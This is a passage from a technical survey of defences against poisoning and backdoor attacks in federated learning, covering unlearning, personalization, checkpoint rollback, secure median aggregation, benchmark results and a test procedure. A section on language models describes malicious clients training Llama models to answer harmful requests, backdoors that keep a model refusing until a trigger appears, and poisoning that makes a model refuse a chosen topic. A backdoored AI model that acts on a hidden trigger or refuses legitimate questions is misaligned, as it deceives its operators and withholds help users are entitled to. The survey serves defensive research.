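*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) instead uses CLIP, a general model trained on captioned images, as the teacher. The server trains the suspect model on its own labelled data to match both the labels and CLIP's answers. The operator then has to trust CLIP's developer, and CLIP must handle the task well.

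Unlearning targets the backdoor directly, but the server needs an approximation of the trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for one by searching for the smallest change to the input that makes the model choose each class. In Wehbi and colleagues' tests with 40% malicious clients, one kind of backdoor still worked more than 36% of the time after this repair.

In SCRUB-FL, each client picks out unusual examples in its own data and trains a small image generator on them, and the server averages the generators. After training, the server produces suspicious images with the combined generator. It trains the model to give every class equal probability on these images while still classifying clean ones correctly.

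This gave the best results in the table, but relied on favourable assumptions. The malicious clients had to train their generators as instructed, and a client that sent a useless one could spoil the average. The paper describes the method as needing no clean data at the server, yet the repair used 500 labelled images from the test set, which may have inflated the accuracy figures.

### Letting each client adapt the model

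Each client can also keep a personal model. In the method that Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, proposed, every client trains the shared model as usual and a second model for its own use. If $F_k(v)$ is the error of personal model $v$ on client $k$'s data and $w^*$ is the shared model, the client minimises

$$F_k(v)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v-w^*\|^2 .$$

The second term penalises distance from the shared model. With $\lambda=0$ the client learns only from its own data, and with a very large $\lambda$ it adopts the shared model. Suppose the model has one parameter, the client's error is $\frac12(v-1)^2$, and attackers have pushed the shared value to −10. The personal value is then $(1-10\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which is −4.5 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.89 for $\lambda=0.01$. A small $\lambda$ protects the client from the attack but also prevents it from using most of what other clients have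 learned.

Across several datasets and three untargeted attacks, honest clients' accuracy was about 6 points higher with Ditto than with the strongest robust alternative. Backdoors are harder to defend against, because training on a client's own data does not push the model away from the backdoor if those data never contain the trigger.

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* with one malicious client among 100. That client took part in every tenth round and could only tamper with its data. On CIFAR-10, patch and blended-image backdoors worked 71–96% of the time in Ditto's personal models. A smaller $\lambda$ helped only slightly and slowed training. Fine-tuning the whole model on each client's data made no difference, even after 50 passes.

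Replacing the last layer worked better. That layer turns the patterns detected by the rest of the network into a final answer. In Qin and colleagues' method, Simple-Tuning, each client resets this layer to random values after training and retrains it on its own data, leaving the other layers unchanged. Those layers still detect the trigger, but the new last layer hasn't learned to connect it to the attacker's label.

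On a large network, resetting and retraining the layer reduced the success rate of a patch backdoor from 89% to 39%, and that of a backdoor using a faint image blended into the photograph from 97.5% to 47%. On a smaller network, both started at about 77%; the patch backdoor fell to 6% and the blended one to 14%. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points because the new layer suited each client's data. Retraining the layer without resetting it barely affected the backdoors.

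The client only has to trust its own data and software. That suits a hospital with plenty of records, but a new phone user has no data to train on. If a client later downloads the shared last layer again, the backdoor will return.

### Returning to an earlier version

Some models are too damaged to repair. If PoisonedFL has reduced a model to guessing, fine-tuning on 2,000 images amounts to training a new model on very little data. The operator can instead restore a saved version, called a checkpoint, which requires no clean data. For a model with a million parameters, 1,000 checkpoints take up about 4 GB.

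To restore a clean checkpoint, the operator must know when the attack began. A collapse in accuracy or the date of a malicious software release may reveal this, but a backdoor can go unnoticed for months. If the attacker was present from the first round, there is no clean checkpoint. Restoring a checkpoint also discards everything the model has learned since, and the attack will happen again unless the operator has removed the attacker or added a defence.

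The 2023 survey describes FedEraser, which is designed to keep the later progress. The server stores past updates and uses them, with corrections from the remaining clients, to rebuild the model without the unwanted client. With 50 clients per round, storing 1,000 rounds of updates for the same model takes 200 GB. Secure aggregation would also hide the individual updates that the server needs.

This kind of removal also brings back the need to identify the attackers. *FedUP* (2025), which prunes the influence of malicious clients, relies on a detector to find them. Attackers can also exploit the removal process. *BadFU* (2025) describes a backdoor that stays hidden during training and becomes active after an unlearning request, so operators should retest the model after removing anyone's contribution.

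### Restoring safety in language models

Malicious clients can also train a language model to answer dangerous requests. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B, an older open model, in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. Three of the ten clients used training data that paired harmful requests with harmful answers. Six alternatives to plain averaging, including Krum and the median, raised safety scores from one automated judge by at most about 5 points.

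In their repair, the server fine-tunes the model after the last round for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some are ordinary questions paired with helpful answers, and others are harmful requests paired with safe answers. The server can take these examples from an existing dataset, generate them with another language model, or generate them with the damaged model itself by adding a reminder to be safe.

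The table shows results with two sets of honest clients' data, LMSYS-Chat and WildChat. "Safe" is the share of answers to harmful requests that the automated judge rated safe, and helpfulness is a score out of 10.

| Model | LMSYS-Chat: safe | Helpfulness | WildChat: safe | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66% | 4.19 | 43% | 4.75 |
| Attack, no repair | 26% | 4.14 | 12% | 4.54 |
| Repair with existing data | 44% | 4.11 | 18% | 4.85 |
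| Repair with another model's data | 84% | 4.23 | 82% | 4.33 |
| Repair with its own data | 73% | 3.73 | 58% | 4.39 |

Data from another model made the attacked model safer than it would have been without an attack. Ye and colleagues report no significant loss of helpfulness, but self-generated data lowered it by 0.4 points on LMSYS-Chat. The repair worked about equally well after each of the seven aggregation rules, with 82–88% of answers judged safe. It also worked with 50 and 100 clients, though the malicious share was always 30%.

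*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) found that the attack also affects a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, which became clearly less safe when 20% of clients were malicious. In the paper's tests, malicious updates were easy to separate from benign ones, so its defence filters out malicious clients before aggregation. Ye and colleagues had found no such separation.

A safety score can miss other kinds of harm. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients taught a federated model to refuse questions on a chosen topic. A test that counts refusals as safe would not reveal this, and repair data full of refusals might not correct it. An operator should also test the model with harmless questions on many topics. The operator should test for backdoors separately, because a model can refuse harmful requests until a trigger appears.

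Further training can undo the repair even if nobody attacks. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety, so a hospital that adapts a repaired model to its own records could make it less safe. The paper also cites evidence that 100 malicious examples can break a model's safety. *Safety Anchor* (2026) argues that repairs often miss some harmful behaviour because a model stores it redundantly across many parameters.

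*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that there is no reliable way to certify that a model remains safe after local fine-tuning, distillation or compression. It recommends running the same safety tests after every update and, where possible, freezing parts of the model during fine-tuning. In a federated system, the safety repair should be the last step before release, and clients that adapt the model afterwards should run the tests themselves.

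### Who carries out the repair

A corrupt server can skip the repair, as it can any defence it runs, or choose "clean" data that preserve a backdoor. Trusted hardware could enforce the repair if the access policy specified both the program and a hash of the clean dataset. Reviewers would then have to inspect the dataset as well as the code.

Clients can repair their own copies of the model without relying on the server, as in Simple-Tuning. But Qin and colleagues tested it only against one client with poisoned data. A server that controls every parameter could try to hide the backdoor in the layers that clients don't retrain.

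## Combining the defences and testing the result

Most systems need one defence against the server and another against the clients, because a corrupt server can skip any filter it is supposed to run, and even an honest server can aggregate poisoned updates.

| Defence | Attacker it covers | Malicious share at which it stops helping | Works under secure aggregation | Whom it trusts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
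| Anomaly detection | Malicious clients | Usually half, or less with varied data | Mostly no | The server | Excludes unusual honest clients |
| Device and identity checks | Fake clients | No fixed share, but no help against hijacked devices | Yes | Whoever runs the registry | Shuts out some honest people |
| Cohort draws that clients verify | A server that packs the cohort | About a third, if rebuilding masks takes two-thirds of the shares | Yes | The key registry | Rounds about 10% longer |
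| Norm bound | Clients with oversized updates | No fixed share, but one persistent client in 20 can plant a backdoor | Yes, with proofs | The server | Slower learning from rare data |
| Noise protecting whole clients | A few clients, whatever they send | More than 3 clients at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Yes | Whoever adds the noise | Accuracy |
| Voting among separate models | Malicious clients, whatever they send | Half the winner's lead in votes | Poorly, because groups are small | The server | Many models to store and run |
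| Median, trimmed mean | Malicious clients | Half, or less with varied data | Not with one plain sum | The server | Rare values lose influence |
| Trusted reference data | Malicious clients | No fixed share, but PoisonedFL won with 17% | Only with extra proofs | The server and the data's supplier | Collecting clean data |
| Several candidate models | A malicious majority | When too few honest clients agree | No, or replaces it | The server, or most of several servers | Slow training or heavy traffic |
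| Proofs of aggregation | A server that falsifies the sum | Does not restrain clients | Yes | The set-up and the list of participants | Void rounds if the server cheats |
| Independent servers | One corrupt server | Depends on the rule they run | Replaces it | One server, or two of three | Traffic between servers |
| Trusted hardware | A corrupt operator | Depends on the program it runs | Yes, or replaces it | The chip maker and code reviewers | Exposed data if the hardware fails |
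| Training without a server | A corrupt server | Half of a client's neighbours, with a median | Yes, in small groups | The other clients | Traffic between clients |
| Repair after training | Backdoors that got through | No fixed share | Yes | Whoever runs the repair | Accuracy and clean data |

An operator will probably have to combine separate defences themselves. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists 14 federated learning platforms, of which only three offer a poisoning defence such as Krum.

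### Defences that conflict

A median is usually found by sorting values, but secure aggregation reveals only their sum. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) calls it unclear whether medians and similar rules can work with existing protocols. But in *Giskard*, Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) showed how to find a median from sums alone. For each parameter, every client answers 1 if its value is at or below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The sum shows which side of the threshold the median is on, and each further question halves the range left to search.

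Suppose four honest clients hold the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker always answers 1. The search starts with the range −2 to 2, and if three or more clients answer 1, the median is at or below the threshold.

| Threshold | Count | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 to 1 |
| 0.9375 | 2 | 0.9375 to 1 |

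The search converges on the true median, 1.0. Clients must prove that each answer is 0 or 1, so an attacker can change a count by at most one. In Giskard, small committees of clients do the counting instead of a server, and the security proof holds only if fewer than a quarter of clients are malicious.

Narrowing a range from a width of 4 to 0.001 takes 12 questions per training round, so the method suits hospitals better than phones, which may disconnect. Adding differential privacy is harder because every count needs noise. By Touat and colleagues' formula, one training round with a million parameters, 12 questions for each and a zCDP budget of 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 2,400 clients on every count. That much noise would make the counts unusable for a cohort of a few thousand. An operator can avoid the problem by using a sign vote, or by letting independent servers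 or an attested program compute the median.

Noise that clients add themselves also weakens robust rules, so it is better to add noise after combining the updates.

Small random cohorts are a problem for medians too, since malicious clients may form a majority by chance. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated a safe cohort size. If a share $m$ of clients is malicious, training lasts $R$ rounds and the operator accepts a probability $q$ that any round has a malicious majority, the cohort should have at least

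$$\frac{\ln(4R/q)}{D}+2 \ \text{clients, where}\quad D=\frac12\ln\frac{1}{4m(1-m)} .$$

With 10% malicious clients, 500 rounds and $q=1\%$, the result is 26. In a test with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training failed when the cohort had fewer than 30 members.

### A keyboard with 11 million phones

This design uses the scale of a Gboard model that Daly and colleagues trained, with 5,000 rounds and 6,500 phones in each round. If 11 million phones share the work equally, each takes part in about three rounds. The model in this design has a million parameters.

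1. A registry independent of the operator admits phones that pass device checks.
2. Phones verify that each cohort is a random draw.
3. Each phone trains on its own data, masks its update and proves that the update's length is at most $T$.
4. An attested program on the server checks the proofs, adds up the updates, adds noise and signs the new model. A public log lists the program.

At the speed reported for ACORN, the proof would take about five minutes on a laboratory machine and longer on a phone. Each round would involve 21 million pairs of phones, so the system also needs a secure aggregation protocol that doesn't require a mask for every pair. Such combinations have been rare in practice. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported more than 20 models trained with noise, only two of which also used secure aggregation.

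The privacy budget is 0.215 zCDP, as in Google's English model. If the noise is independent in each round and has standard deviation $\sigma T$ on the sum, each contribution adds $1/(2\sigma^2)$ to the zCDP total. Three contributions add up to 0.215 when $\sigma$ is about 2.6. Google correlates its noise between rounds, so its figure differs. This budget corresponds to $\varepsilon \approx 3.7$ with $\delta$ at one in a million, and by the earlier calculation it protects against only one malicious phone.

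If each phone added a share of the noise, that share would have a norm of about $33T$ across a million parameters. A norm bound that allowed for this would be far too loose, so the attested program adds the noise instead.

The next table shows the furthest that malicious phones could move the model, ignoring resistance from honest ones.

| Malicious share | Malicious phones per cohort | Shift per round | Shift over 5,000 rounds |
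|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.65 | $0.0001T$ | $0.5T$ |
| 1% | 65 | $0.01T$ | $50T$ |
| 30% | 1,950 | $0.3T$ | $1{,}500T$ |
| 60% | 3,900 | $0.6T$ | $3{,}000T$ |

If 1% of clients are malicious, the noise gives little protection, because 65 phones sending updates in the same direction add $65T$ to the sum, about 25 times the noise's standard deviation. Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests suggest that untargeted poisoning would still reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. A backdoor on rare inputs could succeed, since the attack in *Attack of the Tails* needed only 0.5–1% of clients.

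If attackers control 30% of the phones, they can probably corrupt the model, since PoisonedFL defeated norm bounds with 17%. They could also stall training. If rebuilding the masks takes two-thirds of the shares, a round needs 4,334 phones to respond. The cohort has about 4,550 honest phones, so if the attackers stay silent, the round fails once more than 216 honest phones drop out. At 60%, attackers can stall every round or steer the model as they like.

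If the operator becomes malicious but the hardware remains secure, the operator can stop training but cannot skip the proofs or leave out the noise. If the hardware is also compromised, the attacker can rewrite the model and see the sum of each round's updates without noise. Individual updates stay hidden as long as fewer than 2,168 phones in the cohort collude with the server. This condition is met when 30% of phones collude, but not when 60% do. It also matters that the phones themselves verify the draw that selects the cohort. If the attested program ran the draw, compromising the hardware would also let the attacker fill the cohort with fake phones.

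In Google's own system, phones upload encrypted training examples. The system needs no masks or proofs, but a hardware failure could expose what people typed. Neither version protects against a malicious release of the client software.

### Twenty hospitals with two servers

The hospitals sign a contract, take part in every round with equal weight, and fine-tune 100,000 parameters of an existing model. Two organisations with separate staff run the servers. Before training, each hospital contributes 100 cases to a joint test set of 2,000, and every hospital records the test set's hash.

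The servers find the median by counting. Each hospital splits every 0 or 1 answer into two random parts that add up to it modulo 32, and sends one part to each server. Each server adds up its parts and publishes the totals, which the hospitals combine to update their own copies of the model. With 12 questions per parameter, a hospital uploads about 1.5 MB per round, plus proofs that its answers are valid and tags that expose a falsified total. At RoFL's speed, the proofs would take about 12 minutes per round on a machine with 16 virtual processors, so 50 rounds would take about ten hours.

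Kasyap and colleagues' two-server system could compute a trimmed mean with less work for the hospitals. But its servers see the differences between updates, all multiplied by the same hidden number. If two hospitals shared their updates with a corrupt server, it could work out that number and then everyone else's updates. A designer would need to fix this before using the system.

One per cent of 20 hospitals is less than one hospital, so the plan should assume one malicious member, or 5%. If honest values follow a bell curve, that member shifts the median by about 0.07 standard deviations. Touat and colleagues' bound on the shift, which holds for any distribution, is 1.5 standard deviations. The median may still let an attacker plant a backdoor gradually. Each hospital can weaken a backdoor by resetting the model's last layer and retraining it on its own records.

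With six malicious hospitals, the shift grows to 0.57 standard deviations, or at most 1.9 for any distribution. That can reverse the change to parameters on which the honest hospitals disagree. The test set will expose only large losses in accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points on 2,000 cases and 4.7 points on a rare condition with 40 cases, so a five-point drop for that condition could pass unnoticed.

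With 12 malicious hospitals, the attackers control the median. The test set still helps because its contents were fixed before those hospitals became malicious, and the honest hospitals can return to an earlier model and leave the federation. But the attackers know the test cases and could train a harmful model to do well on them, so each hospital should also test on cases it has shared with no one.

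If one server is corrupt, it cannot read the hospitals' answers. If it reports a false total, the tags expose it and the round stops, so the contract should name a replacement server. A corrupt server working with six hospitals can subtract their answers from the totals, but it then learns only a combined count for the other 14. If both servers are corrupt, they can read each hospital's answers and use them to work out values close to the median to within about 0.001, and other values only roughly. They still cannot overwrite the hospitals' copies of the model.

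Client-level noise doesn't suit this design, because the same amount of noise has 325 times as much effect on an average of 20 updates as on an average of 6,500.

### What BackFed found

Published tests are a weak guide to how such combinations will perform, because they use different data, attacks and measures, as Raj P V and colleagues note. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested many backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions. They trained a model until it stopped improving, attacked it for 300 rounds and then trained it for another 300 without attacks. The attacker controlled 10% of clients, but the server chose each round's cohort at random. The main tests used CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and cohorts of ten, and FEMNIST, with 3,550 clients and cohorts of 30.

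Dao and colleagues also found errors in earlier work. Most attack code added the trigger after the image had been rescaled, although a real attacker has to alter the original. The code for A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger, allowed pixel values that they considered impossible, and the attack became much weaker when they corrected this. The code for 3DFed, an attack meant to evade detectors, contained a faulty version of one detector, DeepSight. The tests of a third attack, Neurotoxin, used the same data for poisoning and for measuring success.

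The table shows average backdoor success over the last 30 attack rounds on CIFAR-10. IBA, like A3FL, optimises its trigger. The last column gives accuracy on FEMNIST without an attack.

| Defence | Fixed patch | Distributed patch | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 38% | 47% | 97% | 100% | 75% |
| Norm bound | 49% | 10% | 47% | 90% | 100% | 73% |
| Median | 60% | 16% | 51% | 99% | 100% | 54% |
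| Trimmed mean | 83% | 42% | 57% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Krum | 5% | 2% | 33% | 32% | 100% | 68% |
| Multi-Krum | 12% | 3% | 35% | 61% | 100% | 73% |
| FLAME | 84% | 50% | 58% | 100% | 100% | 73% |

The distributed patch did worse than the fixed one, the opposite of the original 2020 result. In that earlier test, all the attackers took part together, which rarely happens when cohorts are random. Multi-Krum had an unrealistic advantage because the server was given the number of malicious updates in each round.

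The ranking changed when the attackers sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round. The fixed patch then worked 76% of the time against Krum but almost never against the norm bound or the trimmed mean. A defence can therefore do well against one kind of attack and fail against the other.

The median did little to stop attackers from planting the fixed-patch backdoor, but it made the backdoor fade faster. After the attack, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for six rounds with the median, compared with 263 with plain averaging. Reducing the server's step size so that it applied only a tenth of each combined update slowed the attack but made the backdoor last longer. Dao and colleagues recommend applying 40–60%.

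All these tests assumed an honest server that reads every update, so they don't cover secure aggregation or a corrupt server.

### A test without leaked information

A defence can also look strong because the test gives it information it would not have in real use. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, removed several such leaks from tests of network-intrusion detectors. They kept the server's trusted data separate from the clients' and scaled each input using only training data. They ran every test with six random seeds, and in most tests two of the ten clients were malicious.

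Tusar and Sazid's defence, RepGuard, compares how each client's model represents trusted examples with how a trusted model represents them. When the server did not know the attacker's trigger, the backdoor still worked 49% of the time. The rate fell to 12% when the server also tested client models with the exact trigger. Tusar and Sazid argue that this unrealistic knowledge explains much of the success reported for similar defences.

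RepGuard worked better against weak triggers. When the trigger changed inputs by 0.5 units, the backdoor worked 10% of the time with RepGuard, 23% with FLTrust and 40% without a defence. At 2 units it worked almost every time in all three cases. Adding noise to protect single examples did not stop the backdoor either, which still worked 73% of the time even at $\varepsilon \approx 0.3$.

The study has its own limits. Training lasted only three to five rounds, with one small network and one kind of trigger. The attacker who tried to evade RepGuard did no better than the ordinary one, and Tusar and Sazid concede that recent attacks are stronger.

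### A test procedure

The operator should set pass marks before the first run, for example a maximum loss of accuracy for any group of users.

1. Copy the real system's cohort size, data and number of rounds, and draw clients at random. In a system that picks 10 of 100 clients each round, the chance that a given client takes part in five particular rounds is 1 in 100,000.
2. Train without an attack, with and without the defence. Measure accuracy and how often the trigger fools a clean model. IBA's trigger worked up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so its 100% did not come entirely from the backdoor.
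3. Give the attackers the full defence, including its thresholds, and let them design an attack against it. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, built a defence that switches between rules, then an attack that reduced accuracy by 8–10% more than earlier ones. Rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean also need a run in which the operator has guessed the number of attackers wrongly.
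4. Continue the attack for as many rounds as the real system will train, with all pushes in one direction. Let some attackers leave and return with a new strategy, a tactic mentioned in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025).
5. Combine fake clients with a corrupt server in one scenario. The server enrols the fakes, packs the cohort, reports false dropouts, sends altered models and leaves out noise. Record what it can read and whether honest clients notice.
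6. Measure accuracy separately for clients with rare data, such as dialect speakers, and record how often the defence excludes or shortens their updates.
7. Stop the attack and keep training with honest clients. Count the rounds until backdoor success falls below a set level.
8. Repeat everything with at least six random seeds. Report the average and the spread over the last 10% of rounds, as *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* recommends.

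### Signs that a defence only appears to work

- Backdoor success is low because the model is poor. On one of Tusar and Sazid's datasets, the backdoor worked only 33% of the time with no defence at all, because the classifier was weak.
- The defence ruins normal training. Robust Learning Rate, which reverses changes that too few clients support, stopped four of BackFed's five attacks on FEMNIST but cut accuracy from 75% to 28%.
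- The report gives only a final or average figure. On CIFAR-10, the same defence held the fixed patch to 11% on average at the end of the attack, but success had reached 100% in an earlier round.
- The advantage disappears with more seeds. RepGuard's backdoor rate on very uneven data rose from 36% with three seeds to 48% with six.
- The detector raises alarms when nobody is attacking. BackdoorIndicator, another detector in BackFed, flagged honest updates 99% of the time in rounds without attackers.
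- The attackers only send oversized updates. The trimmed mean held the single-round attack on CIFAR-10 to 1%, but the patient version reached 83%.
- An attack designed to evade the defence does no more harm than an ordinary one. The defence may be strong, but the attack may also be badly designed.
- The server knows the trigger, the number of attackers or the test data.
- Every test assumes an honest server, although the operator wants protection from a corrupt one.
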